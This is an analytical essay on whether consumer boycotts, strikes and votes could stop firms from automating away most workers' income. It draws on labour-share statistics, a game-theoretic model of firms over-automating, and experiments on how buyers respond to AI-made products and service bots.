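# Whether consumer pushback would halt a slide toward automated corporate dystopia before it becomes severe

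## What is the claim, and what would count as halting the slide?

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. Firms have been automating for more than two centuries, and living standards in industrial countries have risen a great deal over that time. But progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old fear that firms in pursuit of profit could automate so much that most people end up with little income and little influence. A common reply is that customers would buy elsewhere, workers would strike, and voters would throw out any government that let this happen, so the slide would stop early.

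An "automated corporate dystopia" is a state in which firms run largely without human workers, most people have little income or say of their own, and they cannot reverse it. The openly speculative blog post *Ascended Economy?* imagines an extreme case, in which a battery maker replaces its workers, managers, owners and finally its human customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a less exotic route, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. "Pushback" is any deliberate resistance to automation by customers, workers or voters. The optimistic claim is that pushback would halt the slide before it became severe, though most of these terms need more precise definitions.

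### Signs of a slide

To tell whether the slide has halted, we need a way to measure it. Four signs cover most of the definition: the share of income that goes to wages, ordinary households' share of spending, dependence on a few firms, and whether voters can still reverse policy. Good statistics exist only for the wage share.

The usual US measure is the labour share, the percentage of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) fell again in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4%. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2% in late 1960. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between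 54% and 57%.

A broader measure takes in the whole economy, government included. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, as reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. (Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) has the same news as a share of gross domestic product. The two totals measure one economy from the income side and the output side, and differ only slightly.)

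Workers' share of income can rise even as they become worse off. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025) puts it at 49.5% in 1929 and 52.9% in 1932, in the depths of the Great Depression. Workers were far worse off in 1932, but their share had risen because profits fell faster than pay. The share can also fall while people keep their jobs, which is roughly what has been happening. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that over the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours worked rose 0.2% and output per hour rose 2.2%, while hourly pay after inflation fell 0.1%.

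The record low in workers' share of US income is not evidence that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers as of November 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). Most of the decline in workers' share since 1960 happened before 2010, well before today's AI systems existed.

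Household spending matters because a firm that sells mostly to the rich, or to other firms, has less to fear from everyone else. Moody's Analytics estimates that the top tenth of Americans by income did 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls "a little hard to define". An older method, which did not adjust for taxes, gave 49.2% for mid-2025. Because the change of method moves the estimate by more than three points, small changes in it deserve little weight. Moody's also finds that this group's spending grew 62% in the five years to the third quarter of 2025, before adjusting for inflation, but the Minneapolis Fed notes in its review of the data that the Moody's analysis has sceptics.

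There is no agreed measure of dependence on a few firms. A practical test is how long a household, small business or government office could manage without its main AI supplier, and how much it would cost to switch to another. Barr described two possible futures in the speech that Reuters covered. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity that helps small businesses thrive. If a handful of companies win, the gains go to their owners.

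Voters' power to reverse policy is the hardest sign to measure and probably the most important, because without it even a high wage share would depend on firms still needing workers. Voters who keep this power can use taxes and public payments to make up for a low wage share. The test would be whether a newly elected government could, within its term, undo a policy that favoured automation, and whether firms would then comply. *Ascended Economy?* predicts that a fully automated economy would end even the belief that the right election could reverse the situation.

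### What "severe" means

A slide counts as severe once the labour share is below 40%, no other income makes up the loss for most households, and either a few firms supply things people cannot do without or elected governments have repeatedly tried to change course and failed. Any cut-off is a choice, but a vague one would let either side claim it was right whatever happened. The US labour share has fallen by more than 13 points since 1960, and a second fall of that size would leave it a little under 40%. A severe slide is still short of the full dystopia, because it might be reversible with great difficulty.

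By this standard, the United States in late 2026 is not close to a severe dystopia. Its wage share is at a record low but still a dozen percentage points above the line, and Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the November midterm elections. Someone who considers a 45% wage share severe could set the line there, but would then have to expect a response sooner.

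### Exit and voice at a phone company

Suppose a phone company with ten million customers closes its call centre, lays off 2,000 agents and gives their calls to an AI system. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, divides people's responses to a worsening organisation into exit and voice. Exit is leaving, such as by cancelling or buying elsewhere. Voice is trying to change a firm or government while still subject to it, by complaint, protest, strike or vote. Here, customers can exit by switching to a rival. Staff can use voice by striking before the closure, and voters can use it by demanding a legal right to speak to a human.

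Exit can be powerful even when few customers leave. Say the AI system saves the company $60 million a year and an average customer brings in $200 of annual profit (both figures are invented). The company then loses money on the change if more than 300,000 customers, only 3% of the total, leave because of it. But a manager who sees cancellations rise cannot easily tell whether people left over the AI, the price or the reception. Exit also depends on customers having a better alternative. If every phone company automates its calls, angry customers just switch from one to another, and no company ends up worse off.

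People use voice to tell the company what is wrong, and it still works where leaving is impossible or very difficult. A law also binds all the phone companies at once, so none of them loses business to a rival by obeying. But voice takes effort. A strike needs organisation, and it hurts the company only while the company still needs the strikers. A law needs a majority to pass it and officials to enforce it, and the company can lobby against it at every stage.

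Now suppose the pushback gets results. There are several things it might have achieved, and people tend to call all of them stopping the machine:

- The company puts off the closure for two years and then goes ahead. This is delay.
- A new law gives every caller the right to reach a person, so the company keeps 200 of the 2,000 agents and the AI takes the remaining calls. This is reshaping.
- The closure goes ahead in full, and the agents get severance pay or a public benefit. This is compensation.
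- Years later the company and its rivals still employ most of their agents, because replacing them would have cost more than it saved. This is a halt.

For a whole economy, a halt means that the four signs stop getting worse for many years, and that they would have kept getting worse without the pushback. If the company rehires its agents because the AI system turns out to do the job badly, the slide has stopped, but not because of public pushback.

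The slide could be halted even if automation continues. A country could automate most of its work, pay every citizen a share of the proceeds and keep elections that change policy, and few people would call that a dystopia. Compensation and reshaping can therefore count as halting the slide, provided they are large enough and the people who benefit keep the power to defend them. A single severance cheque is not enough. A permanent payment might be, though whoever pays it could later stop.

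### Why a slump in sales is not pushback

The 2,000 former agents will spend less because they are poorer. If enough firms cut jobs in the same way, sales will fall across the economy. This resembles exit on a company's books, but it isn't consumer pushback, because nobody has decided to resist anything.

When people spend less because they have lost income, most of the loss falls on restaurants, shops and landlords who had no part in the decision to automate, and the phone company loses little. Businesses with falling sales often look for costs to cut, so the slump may bring more automation. The order of events matters most for the optimistic claim. People can boycott or vote while they are still comfortable but worried, whereas this fall in spending comes only after they have lost income, so it cannot show that resistance would stop the slide before the harm arrived. It may still slow automation,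 but that is a separate argument about how markets correct themselves.

### The optimistic argument in five premises

Optimists seldom set out their reasoning in full. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences gives the closest scholarly version in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment and similar forecasts. Jedlička objects that these forecasts include only feedback that makes things worse, not feedback that would slow the decline, and that they treat people as onlookers. Jedlička thinks a smooth transition to a society without human power is unlikely, at least without attempts at serious revolt, and adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers of the past.

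That falls some way short of what the optimist needs. An attempted revolt can fail, and Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. To get from "people will resist" to "the slide will stop in time" takes five premises:

1. People notice the harm and dislike it.
2. Enough of them act together.
3. Their action costs firms or politicians more than automation gains them.
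4. It comes before lock-in, a state in which reversing a technology has become so costly that it continues even when most people dislike it.
5. It lasts.

All five conditions must hold for the same effort at resistance. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about a third. An argument can therefore be plausible at every step and still more likely than not to fail. But resistance can succeed by more than one route, so if a boycott collapses, a law might still work. These routes are not independent, though, because apathy or dependence would weaken all of them.

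The opposing case can hold even if the public is unhappy with automation. Its defenders can accept most of the listed premises and reject one, though they disagree about which one.

Some doubt that people will object in the way the argument requires, because a customer who calls an automated service gets through at once and pays a lower bill, while the losses fall on strangers and are hard to trace to any one decision. Jedlička makes the related point that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more politically than its true cause. Experiments that measure what buyers will pay for human work provide direct evidence on whether people will object.

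Others accept that people dislike this kind of automation but doubt that they will act together against it. Each customer would rather someone else took the trouble to switch, and answering an opinion poll requires no sacrifice. The test for customers is the record of organised boycotts, and the test for voters is whether worry about jobs leads to binding rules.

The premise about cost is the most disputed. If competition drives firms that refuse to automate out of business, a boycott has to threaten them with something worse than closure. This raises the question of why firms automate even when the lost wages hurt them all. Earlier revolts against machines show what happened when workers did impose heavy costs. Disputes over data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, test whether opponents do better where a few officials can refuse a permit. The worry behind gradual disempowerment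 is that strikes and even votes lose force once firms and states can do without people's work.

Lock-in makes the dispute one about timing. Jedlička attributes it more to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others than to technical merit, and gives the example of railway gauges, which a British law of 1846 and the American Civil War helped to settle. The phone company is locked in once it has sold the building, lost touch with its trained agents and rebuilt its billing around the AI. A majority could still want the old service back, but the company might no longer know how to provide it.

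A victory may not last, because the public's attention moves on and a firm can try again next year. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to create a bloc of people who depend on it for their livelihoods and would defend it, so resistance may face more opponents over time. The best evidence on whether a victory lasts comes from technologies that the public did stop. A victory may also hold only in some places. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, and a phone company that has to keep its agents in one country can often send the calls to another.

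## Why would firms automate away their own customers' wages?

The 2,000 agents the phone company lays off are also its customers, but their lost wages give it little reason to hesitate. If all of them gave up their phones, the company would lose $400,000 of profit a year, less than 1% of the $60 million it saves. Other businesses bear nearly all of the loss from the agents' reduced spending.

When a firm lays off workers, other firms lose sales, and the firm doing the layoffs does not bear that loss. Economists call this a demand externality. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), the economists Falk and Tsoukalas model it mathematically and conclude that firms will cause the damage even if they foresee it perfectly, and that the firms' owners will be among the losers. *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (Ganz, 2026) describes an earlier version of the idea in Marx, who thought competition forces firms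 to undermine the economy they all depend on.

### How the model works

Imagine a sector with N identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks to do and chooses what share of them, a, to automate. Three quantities drive the choice:

- The saving per automated task is s = w − c, where w is the wage for the task and c is the cost of having AI do it.
- The demand lost per automated task is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. A worker who loses the task recovers a share η of the wage, through a new job or public support, so the worker's income falls by (1 − η)w. Workers spend a share λ of their income in this sector, so the sector's sales fall by λ times that amount.
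- The friction k is the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm's work. Firms hand over the easy tasks before the hard ones, so the extra cost of automating one more task is ka, which grows as a grows.

The firms share the sector's sales equally. When one of them automates a task, the sector loses ℓ in sales, but that firm loses only ℓ/N. It goes on automating until the saving, less its own part of the lost sales, no longer covers the friction. That happens when s − ℓ/N = ka, so each firm chooses

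a = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Now suppose that one person owned all N firms and wanted the highest total profit. This owner would feel the whole loss of ℓ from each automated task and would stop sooner, at

a = (s − ℓ)/k.

Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. The term ℓ(1 − 1/N) is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. Dividing by k converts it from money into a share of tasks: if friction rises slowly, firms automate many more tasks before it stops them. (Where a formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the firm automates nothing or everything.)

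### A worked example

Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and the cost of AI is 0.3, so s = 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of any wages they lose, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. There are five firms, and k = 1.

Each firm bears a fifth of the lost sales, or 0.07 per task, and automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks. Their joint profit would be highest if each automated 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%, so the firms overshoot by 28 percentage points.

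The table below shows why none of them stops at 35%. It gives how much more or less one firm earns per task, in units of the wage, than it would if no firm automated. The figures come from the model's profit formula, sa − ka²/2, minus ℓ times the average share that all five firms automate.

| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
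| This firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Whatever the others do, a firm earns 0.039 more by automating 63% than by stopping at 35%. All five firms face the same payoffs, so they all automate 63% and each ends up with 0.022, a little over a third of the 0.061 it would have had if all five had stopped at 35%. A firm that held back alone would do worse than if AI had never arrived. Workers lose more than owners do. Their total income, including what they recover, falls to 56% of its original level, compared with 76% if the firms had stopped at 35%.

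With only one firm the gap disappears, because a monopolist has no rivals to pass the loss to. With two firms the automated share is about 53%, and with very many it approaches 70%. At that point, with these numbers, lost sales and friction cancel out the entire profit from automating. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst overshoot in industries with many small competitors. But the monopolist's restraint depends on its laid-off workers having spent half their income with it. No employer outside a company town is in that position. Most are like the phone company and behave almost as if they had very many rivals.

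The trap can be much harsher when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.6 per task, there is no friction, and workers spend all their income in the sector. Each automated task then saves 0.4 but eliminates 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in sales, so the five firms together would earn the most by automating nothing. But the firm that automates a task saves the full 0.4 and loses only 0.14 in sales, so every firm automates everything.

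### Why knowing about the trap does not get firms out of it

The formula for a firm's choice contains no term for what its rivals do. A manager who has read the paper and fully agrees with it should still automate 63%, because automating less would cost the firm money whatever its rivals do.

An agreement to hold back has the same weakness. Suppose four of the five firms sign one and automate 42%, the share that maximises their combined profit, while the fifth stays outside and automates 63%. Each member earns 0.044 and the outsider earns 0.081, more than the 0.061 it would get if everyone joined. Members have reason to leave too, and Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated, or undo the automation once somebody cheats.

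They then test several policies against the same formula. A basic income gives everyone the same payment, with or without a job, so it raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount and leaves the gain from automating one more task unchanged. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Profit-sharing reduces automation slightly, because workers spend some of what they receive. But even if firms handed over all their profits, the automated share would fall only from 63% to 58%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back ten cents in sales.

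Retraining changes ℓ directly. If it raised the share of lost wages that workers recover from 30% to 60%, the gap would shrink from 28 points to 16, and if they recovered all of their lost wages, the gap would close. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen, because earlier waves of displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

The narrow test for all these policies is whether they bring automation back to the level that maximizes the firms' joint profit, which is a different goal from preventing an automated corporate dystopia. A basic income would leave firms automating 63% of tasks, but it could give people enough to live on, and so might still halt the slide. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would raise living standards and buy time.

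The policy that does pass their test is an automation tax, a charge on each automated task that makes a firm pay for the demand loss it imposes on others. In the example it is 0.35 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.28. A firm's saving per task drops from 0.7 to 0.42, it still bears 0.07 of the lost sales, and it stops automating at 35%. The tax rate doesn't have to be exactly right, because the profit that firms lose grows with the square of the gap between their level of automation and 35%. A tax of 0.14 closes half the gap but recovers three quarters of the lost profit.

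To collect the tax, a government would have to find out which tasks each firm had automated, and a country that acted alone might push the automation abroad. Firms would also have good reason to fight the tax. If the government keeps the money, each firm ends up at −0.037, worse off than in the trap. If the government returns the money to firms in equal shares, each ends up at 0.061, but the workers who lost their jobs get nothing.

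### Cheaper AI and better AI

If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.1, firms automate 83% of tasks and the level that maximises joint profit rises to 55%, so the gap is still 28 points. If AI does more work per task than a person does, the gap widens and a tax of 0.28 would no longer be enough. A firm that automates can then produce more than its rivals and take sales from them, which gives it an extra reason to automate further. Once all the firms have done this, their market shares are back where they started. Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place.

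### How much depends on the assumptions

In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the sector, which exaggerates the loss of demand. If they spent half their profits there, firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. The gap closes only if owners spend all their profits there, and in practice they save more of their income than workers do.

Wages are also fixed in the model, whereas layoffs would normally push them down and make people cheaper to keep. If the wage falls from 1 to 0.8, firms automate only 44% of tasks and the gap narrows to 22 points. But workers' total income is 55% of its original level, almost the same as with fixed wages, because more of them have jobs but each earns less. If wages fell to the cost of AI, firms would have no reason to automate, but workers would earn only that much. New firms would widen the gap, because it grows with the number of competitors,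 N.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, change how firms pay for work and get a somewhat more hopeful result. In their model every firm already uses AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists alongside it on a fixed payroll, or let much of the team go and pay an outside supplier for AI by the job. The team earns a bigger margin on each dollar of sales, so it is worth keeping only if sales are high enough. To use invented figures, suppose a team costs an extra $100,000 and earns an extra 20 cents per dollar of sales, so a firm needs $500,000 of sales to justify it. If every firm keeps its team, the teams' wages might hold each firm's sales at $600,000, but if every firm automates, sales might drop to $400,000. Both situations are stable. All the firms earn more when everyone keeps a team, but once the teams have gone, no firm gains by rebuilding its own.

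Flexible wages do not remove this trap, and local ownership can make it more likely, because payments to the AI supplier leave the region whoever owns the firms. But a temporary policy may be enough to escape it. Banerjee and Wang propose a transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams, which would fall to zero once the teams were back. The tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose would have to last as long as automation reduces workers' income. If Banerjee and Wang are right, a brief period of public pressure could have a lasting effect. However, their result holds only while human teams earn the better margin, and the economy can tip into automation as AI gets better at working alone.

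Neither of these models has a central bank that responds to the slump, but *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes one. In its model, workers spend all they earn and owners save a good deal, so automation lowers spending and can cause a slump if policy does not respond. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, automation produces a boom instead, and workers eventually consume more than before because the economy grows by more than their share of it shrinks.

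The central bank may not manage this on its own. Real wages have to fall at first, and this happens through higher prices because employers rarely cut cash pay. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help with both problems, and they stress that a slump is a possibility, not their forecast. So ordinary economic policy might address the lost consumer spending without any pushback from consumers. Workers would still have a smaller share of income and of whatever influence goes with it.

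Nobody has yet confirmed the trap with data. Falk and Tsoukalas say that the sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and that too few workers have been displaced so far to detect it.

### The case that new demand will replace the old

In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional account of a near future where AI takes over white-collar work. In the scenario, laid-off workers spend less, companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs, and the cycle repeats until unemployment reaches 10% and mortgages start to fail. Stocks fell the week the piece spread. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in the newsletter Economic Forces (2026) that the scenario contradicts several rules from the first chapter of an introductory economics textbook.

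Albrecht objects that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to somebody. If labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings fund investment. This is a good answer to Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates. But it doesn't rule out a slump, because output equals income in recessions too. The same accounting holds in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where the economy can still shrink because owners prefer to save and firms with weak sales do not want to invest.

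Investment may also put money back into the economy without much of it reaching workers. According to Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), a large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once running. The same sum invested in other industries would support more than 10,000 jobs on average. Construction and equipment-making add some jobs while the centre is being built, but Krugman thinks data centres have so far been drawing investment away from other uses.

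Albrecht's main argument is that prices are a natural brake on the spiral, which Citrini thought had none. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers spend the money they save on something else, which creates work. Cash machines, which were supposed to eliminate bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose.

This weakens the claim that the trap harms everyone. In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before. When spending falls, prices fall, so customers gain from cheaper goods what firms lose in sales. The model measures incomes in money rather than in what the money will buy, and the two economists admit that this understates the benefits of more productive AI. But a call-centre agent who loses her job and recovers 30% of her wage would need prices to fall by 70% to live as before, and cheaper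 phone calls are unlikely to bring rents down that far.

Albrecht also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people should do whatever they are least bad at relative to others. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. For each unit of care it provides, the AI gives up ten units of coding, while a person gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the caring to people. This gives people useful work but does not set their pay, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. If employers can buy as much AI as they want at 0.3 per task, they have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same task.

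The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar argument from history in an essay by its partner David George. This is an investor's view, since the firm has put billions into AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. George calls the fear of mass unemployment a "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Farm mechanisation eliminated about a third of US employment in the early twentieth century, and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. The spreadsheet eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs, while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million.

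George's examples are real, and in the model they amount to a claim that η will be greater than 1, meaning displaced workers end up earning more than before. The externality then changes sign. If η were 1.2, the five firms would automate 72% of tasks when 80% would be best for them jointly, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. But an economy can gain 1.5 million analysts without the bookkeepers becoming analysts. The farm transition also took decades, and the slide depends on how much income people recover while they still have bills to pay.

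The speed of re-employment is central to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In its model, displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share differently, but the same proportional fall would take its figure from 52.8% to 39.6%, just under the 40% threshold for a severe slide. Total pay would still hold steady if the economy grew by a third, so the outcome for most households would depend on who was still earning and what the government did for the rest.

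*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) presents a model with flexible prices in which automation can lower consumption, as pessimists expect, or raise it, as optimists expect. Consumption falls when automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes it harder for them to move up, scraps a lot of old equipment and enriches only a few owners. It rises when the productivity gains are larger and more households own a share of them. A rough comparison with US data puts the US near the boundary between the two outcomes. Bayraktar chose several of the important parameters instead of estimating them, so the paper is weak evidence for either side, though it suggests that neither outcome is inevitable.

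### What would make a single firm hold back

Albrecht disputes generalizing from a few companies to the whole economy, but that objection doesn't give any company a reason to keep staff for the sake of their spending. If the optimists are right, firms won't need such a reason, because new customers and jobs will appear. Otherwise, firms could keep automating even as they lose customers. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a shrinking market makes firms automate more, because a firm with fewer sales is less able to afford a fixed payroll.

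Deliberate pushback could work where a slump does not, because customers can aim it at the firm responsible. Suppose enough customers leave a firm as it automates that each extra automated task costs it 0.28 in profit, which is 28% of the wage for the task in the example. The firm would then stop automating at 35%, as it would under the tax, and the customers it lost would go to rivals that had kept more people. Customers would have to keep imposing this penalty even when the automated service was cheaper.

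## Do consumers turn away from automated products?

Customers might keep refusing an automated product that is cheaper or better for two reasons. Some may value a thing more because a person made it. Others may not care who made it but want to punish a company for getting rid of its staff. The evidence on these two motives is quite different.

Opinion polls are a weak guide to both, so it is more useful to look at what people do when their choice means giving something up.

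### An experiment with computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) directly tested whether consumers turn away from automated products in *Creative destruction*. Between July and September 2026, they ran three studies in which 1,025 Americans designed or bought more than 1,600 computer games for real money. They wanted to know whether people would still have a role in making things once AI could do it alone. People might keep that role because they have better taste than AI, or because buyers care that a human was involved.

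In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris or Pong, and typed requests to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game. They had three rounds of requests and had to try the game before each one. For comparison, a language model designed games from the same starting points without human help. It got one standard prompt, asking it to make the game more creative, engaging and fun, and its reply went to the same coding agent. It could not test the result or try again.

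The same people then acted as buyers. Each of them tried a new game and the basic game it came from, then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new one for at least a minute. A spinner then picked a random price. A buyer who had said 40 cents would pay 25 cents if the spinner landed on 25, and would play the basic game for free if it landed on 60. Buyers do best by giving their true limit, because their answer affects whether they buy the game but not the price. Economists call this limit willingness to pay.

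For about a minute of play, the average was $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. Even the lower figure is roughly twice what a cinema ticket costs per minute.

Professionals did better than amateurs but still lost to the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators make games in the second study, and in the third they offered these, along with amateur and AI games, to 549 new buyers. The professionals' games trailed the AI's by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the offers varied), about half the gap between amateurs and AI in the first study. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The creativity rating is surprising, because one would expect people to have an edge there. Part of the reason may be that an AI can produce ideas with almost no effort. The AI sent the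 coding agent a single message, averaging 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over all their rounds.

The designers did not expect this. Amateurs predicted that the AI's games would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that workers who do not expect AI to replace them have little reason to retrain. Such workers also have little reason to organise against AI while they still have bargaining power.

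The studies also tested whether buyers cared who had designed a game, which only some of them knew. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones when they did not know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Both figures are below the 10-cent gap in the first study because they include the professionals' games and the buyers from the third study. Buyers who did not know the designer could not guess it. They put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones. Those who did know had paid attention, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

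The experiment does not rule out a modest preference for human work. The paper's statistics imply a margin of error of about six cents either way on the difference between 6.8 and 6.0 cents, so the label could have moved the gap by several cents without the studies detecting it. But any such preference was too weak to cancel the AI's lead, since buyers who knew that no human had designed a game still offered clearly more for it than for a human-designed one.

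They were also rejecting work that other people enjoyed doing, though a buyer comparing two games on a screen can't see that enjoyment. Seven in eight designers at least moderately enjoyed making their games. At the start of a task, designers would have given up an average of 41 cents to do it rather than skip it, though this partly reflects the bonus they expected.

### What the games leave out

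All the human designers in the experiment used AI to write their code. The label told buyers that a person had worked with an AI, so anyone who objects to AI altogether had no acceptable game to pick. The experiment measures a preference for human design. Because nobody had lost a job, it provides little evidence about whether people would punish a company for layoffs.

A one-minute game is also unusually easy to judge, because the player can tell at once whether it is fun, and the player will never meet the person who made it. By contrast, an elderly man who pays someone to visit twice a week is buying company as well as clean sheets. A pupil may work harder for a teacher whose good opinion matters to them, and nobody can tell after a minute whether a year of lessons will be any good. These are reasons to expect a stronger preference for people in care and teaching, but the person receiving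 the service often does not pay for it. If an insurer or a local council buys the care and the AI version costs a tenth as much, the patient's preference may have little influence.

A survey by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, suggests that attitudes to automation vary by task. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that ranged from booking travel to support in emotional distress. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication than anything to do with mental health, physical health or their professional work. Many wanted the AI to do much of a task while a human kept the final say. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, which gives some reason to doubt that these preferences would hold if the human option were much more expensive. Respondents were also only answering a questionnaire,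 so they paid nothing extra for choosing a human.

The best evidence for a human premium comes from art, at least in ratings. In a 2023 study by Bellaiche and colleagues, people rated AI-made pictures more highly when they were labelled as human-made. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found in 2021 that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when they buy something for its symbolic meaning. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that their result may not extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, and they think familiarity between maker and buyer might bring out a preference that a label does not. They do expect their result to apply to the creative work behind many mid-level jobs. This division of the market seems right to me, though discouraging. Few people ask who drew the picture on a cereal box, even though a collector may pay more for a painting because of who painted it.

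### Why people dislike automated service

Most customers choose a phone contract or a hotel for reasons other than its customer service. However, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* that people rate a service lower when they think a bot provided it, even if the service is identical. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), the experiments covered coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies, and in some of them the researchers told people that a chatbot was human.

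People react this way because they assume the company brought in the bot to cut costs at their expense. ERIM's *Consumer reactions to automation*, presented at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes the same belief and links it to lower satisfaction, worse online reviews and less willingness to use or recommend the firm. Bots may be particularly ill-suited to handling complaints. In three experiments in *Does Smart Service Recovery Harm Customer Orientation* (Girão Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), people thought a company cared less about its customers when AI dealt with a service failure, because the AI seemed to lack empathy.

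In all of these cases, customers object to how the company treats them and rarely to how it treats the agents who used to do the work. Companies can therefore overcome the objection fairly easily. Castelo and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared when firms shared their savings through lower prices, and that people preferred the bot when it was clearly better than a human. In one experiment, answering every question and being much faster was enough.

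The phone company's AI system saves it $60 million a year, or $6 for each of its ten million customers. If it gives half of that back as a discount of 25 cents a month, it keeps $30 million, enough to cover the loss of 150,000 customers instead of 300,000. Customers may not notice a discount that small. A company that automated tutoring or home care could offer a much larger one, because wages make up most of the price. So people may have to pay the most extra for a human in the services where they most want one.

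Castelo said in 2023 that many bots were "honestly pretty crappy", and customers who distrusted them were often right. AI has improved a great deal since then. Dislike based on bad service should weaken as service improves, though a reputation for cost cutting may take longer to fade.

### Anger over lost jobs

Customers react to layoffs in their purchases as well as in surveys. Using sales data, Landsman and Stremersch (2020) found in *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs* that firms sell less in a country after announcing mass layoffs there, and that their advertising there becomes less effective. Investors seem to react too. *Don't Downsize This! Social Reactions to Mass Dismissals on Twitter* (2025) links angry online reactions to significant falls in the market value of the firms that cut jobs. These findings are the best evidence for the optimist's view because they show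 that anger about other people's jobs can cost a company money.

However, *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025) found that layoffs made people angrier when the jobs went abroad than when they were cut for other reasons, such as automation. The paper drew on nine experiments with 5,568 people, 29,045 responses in an online community and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union. People saw offshoring as a breach of an unwritten contract under which companies support the society they belong to, and the effect was stronger when the company, its workers and its customers were all from the same country.

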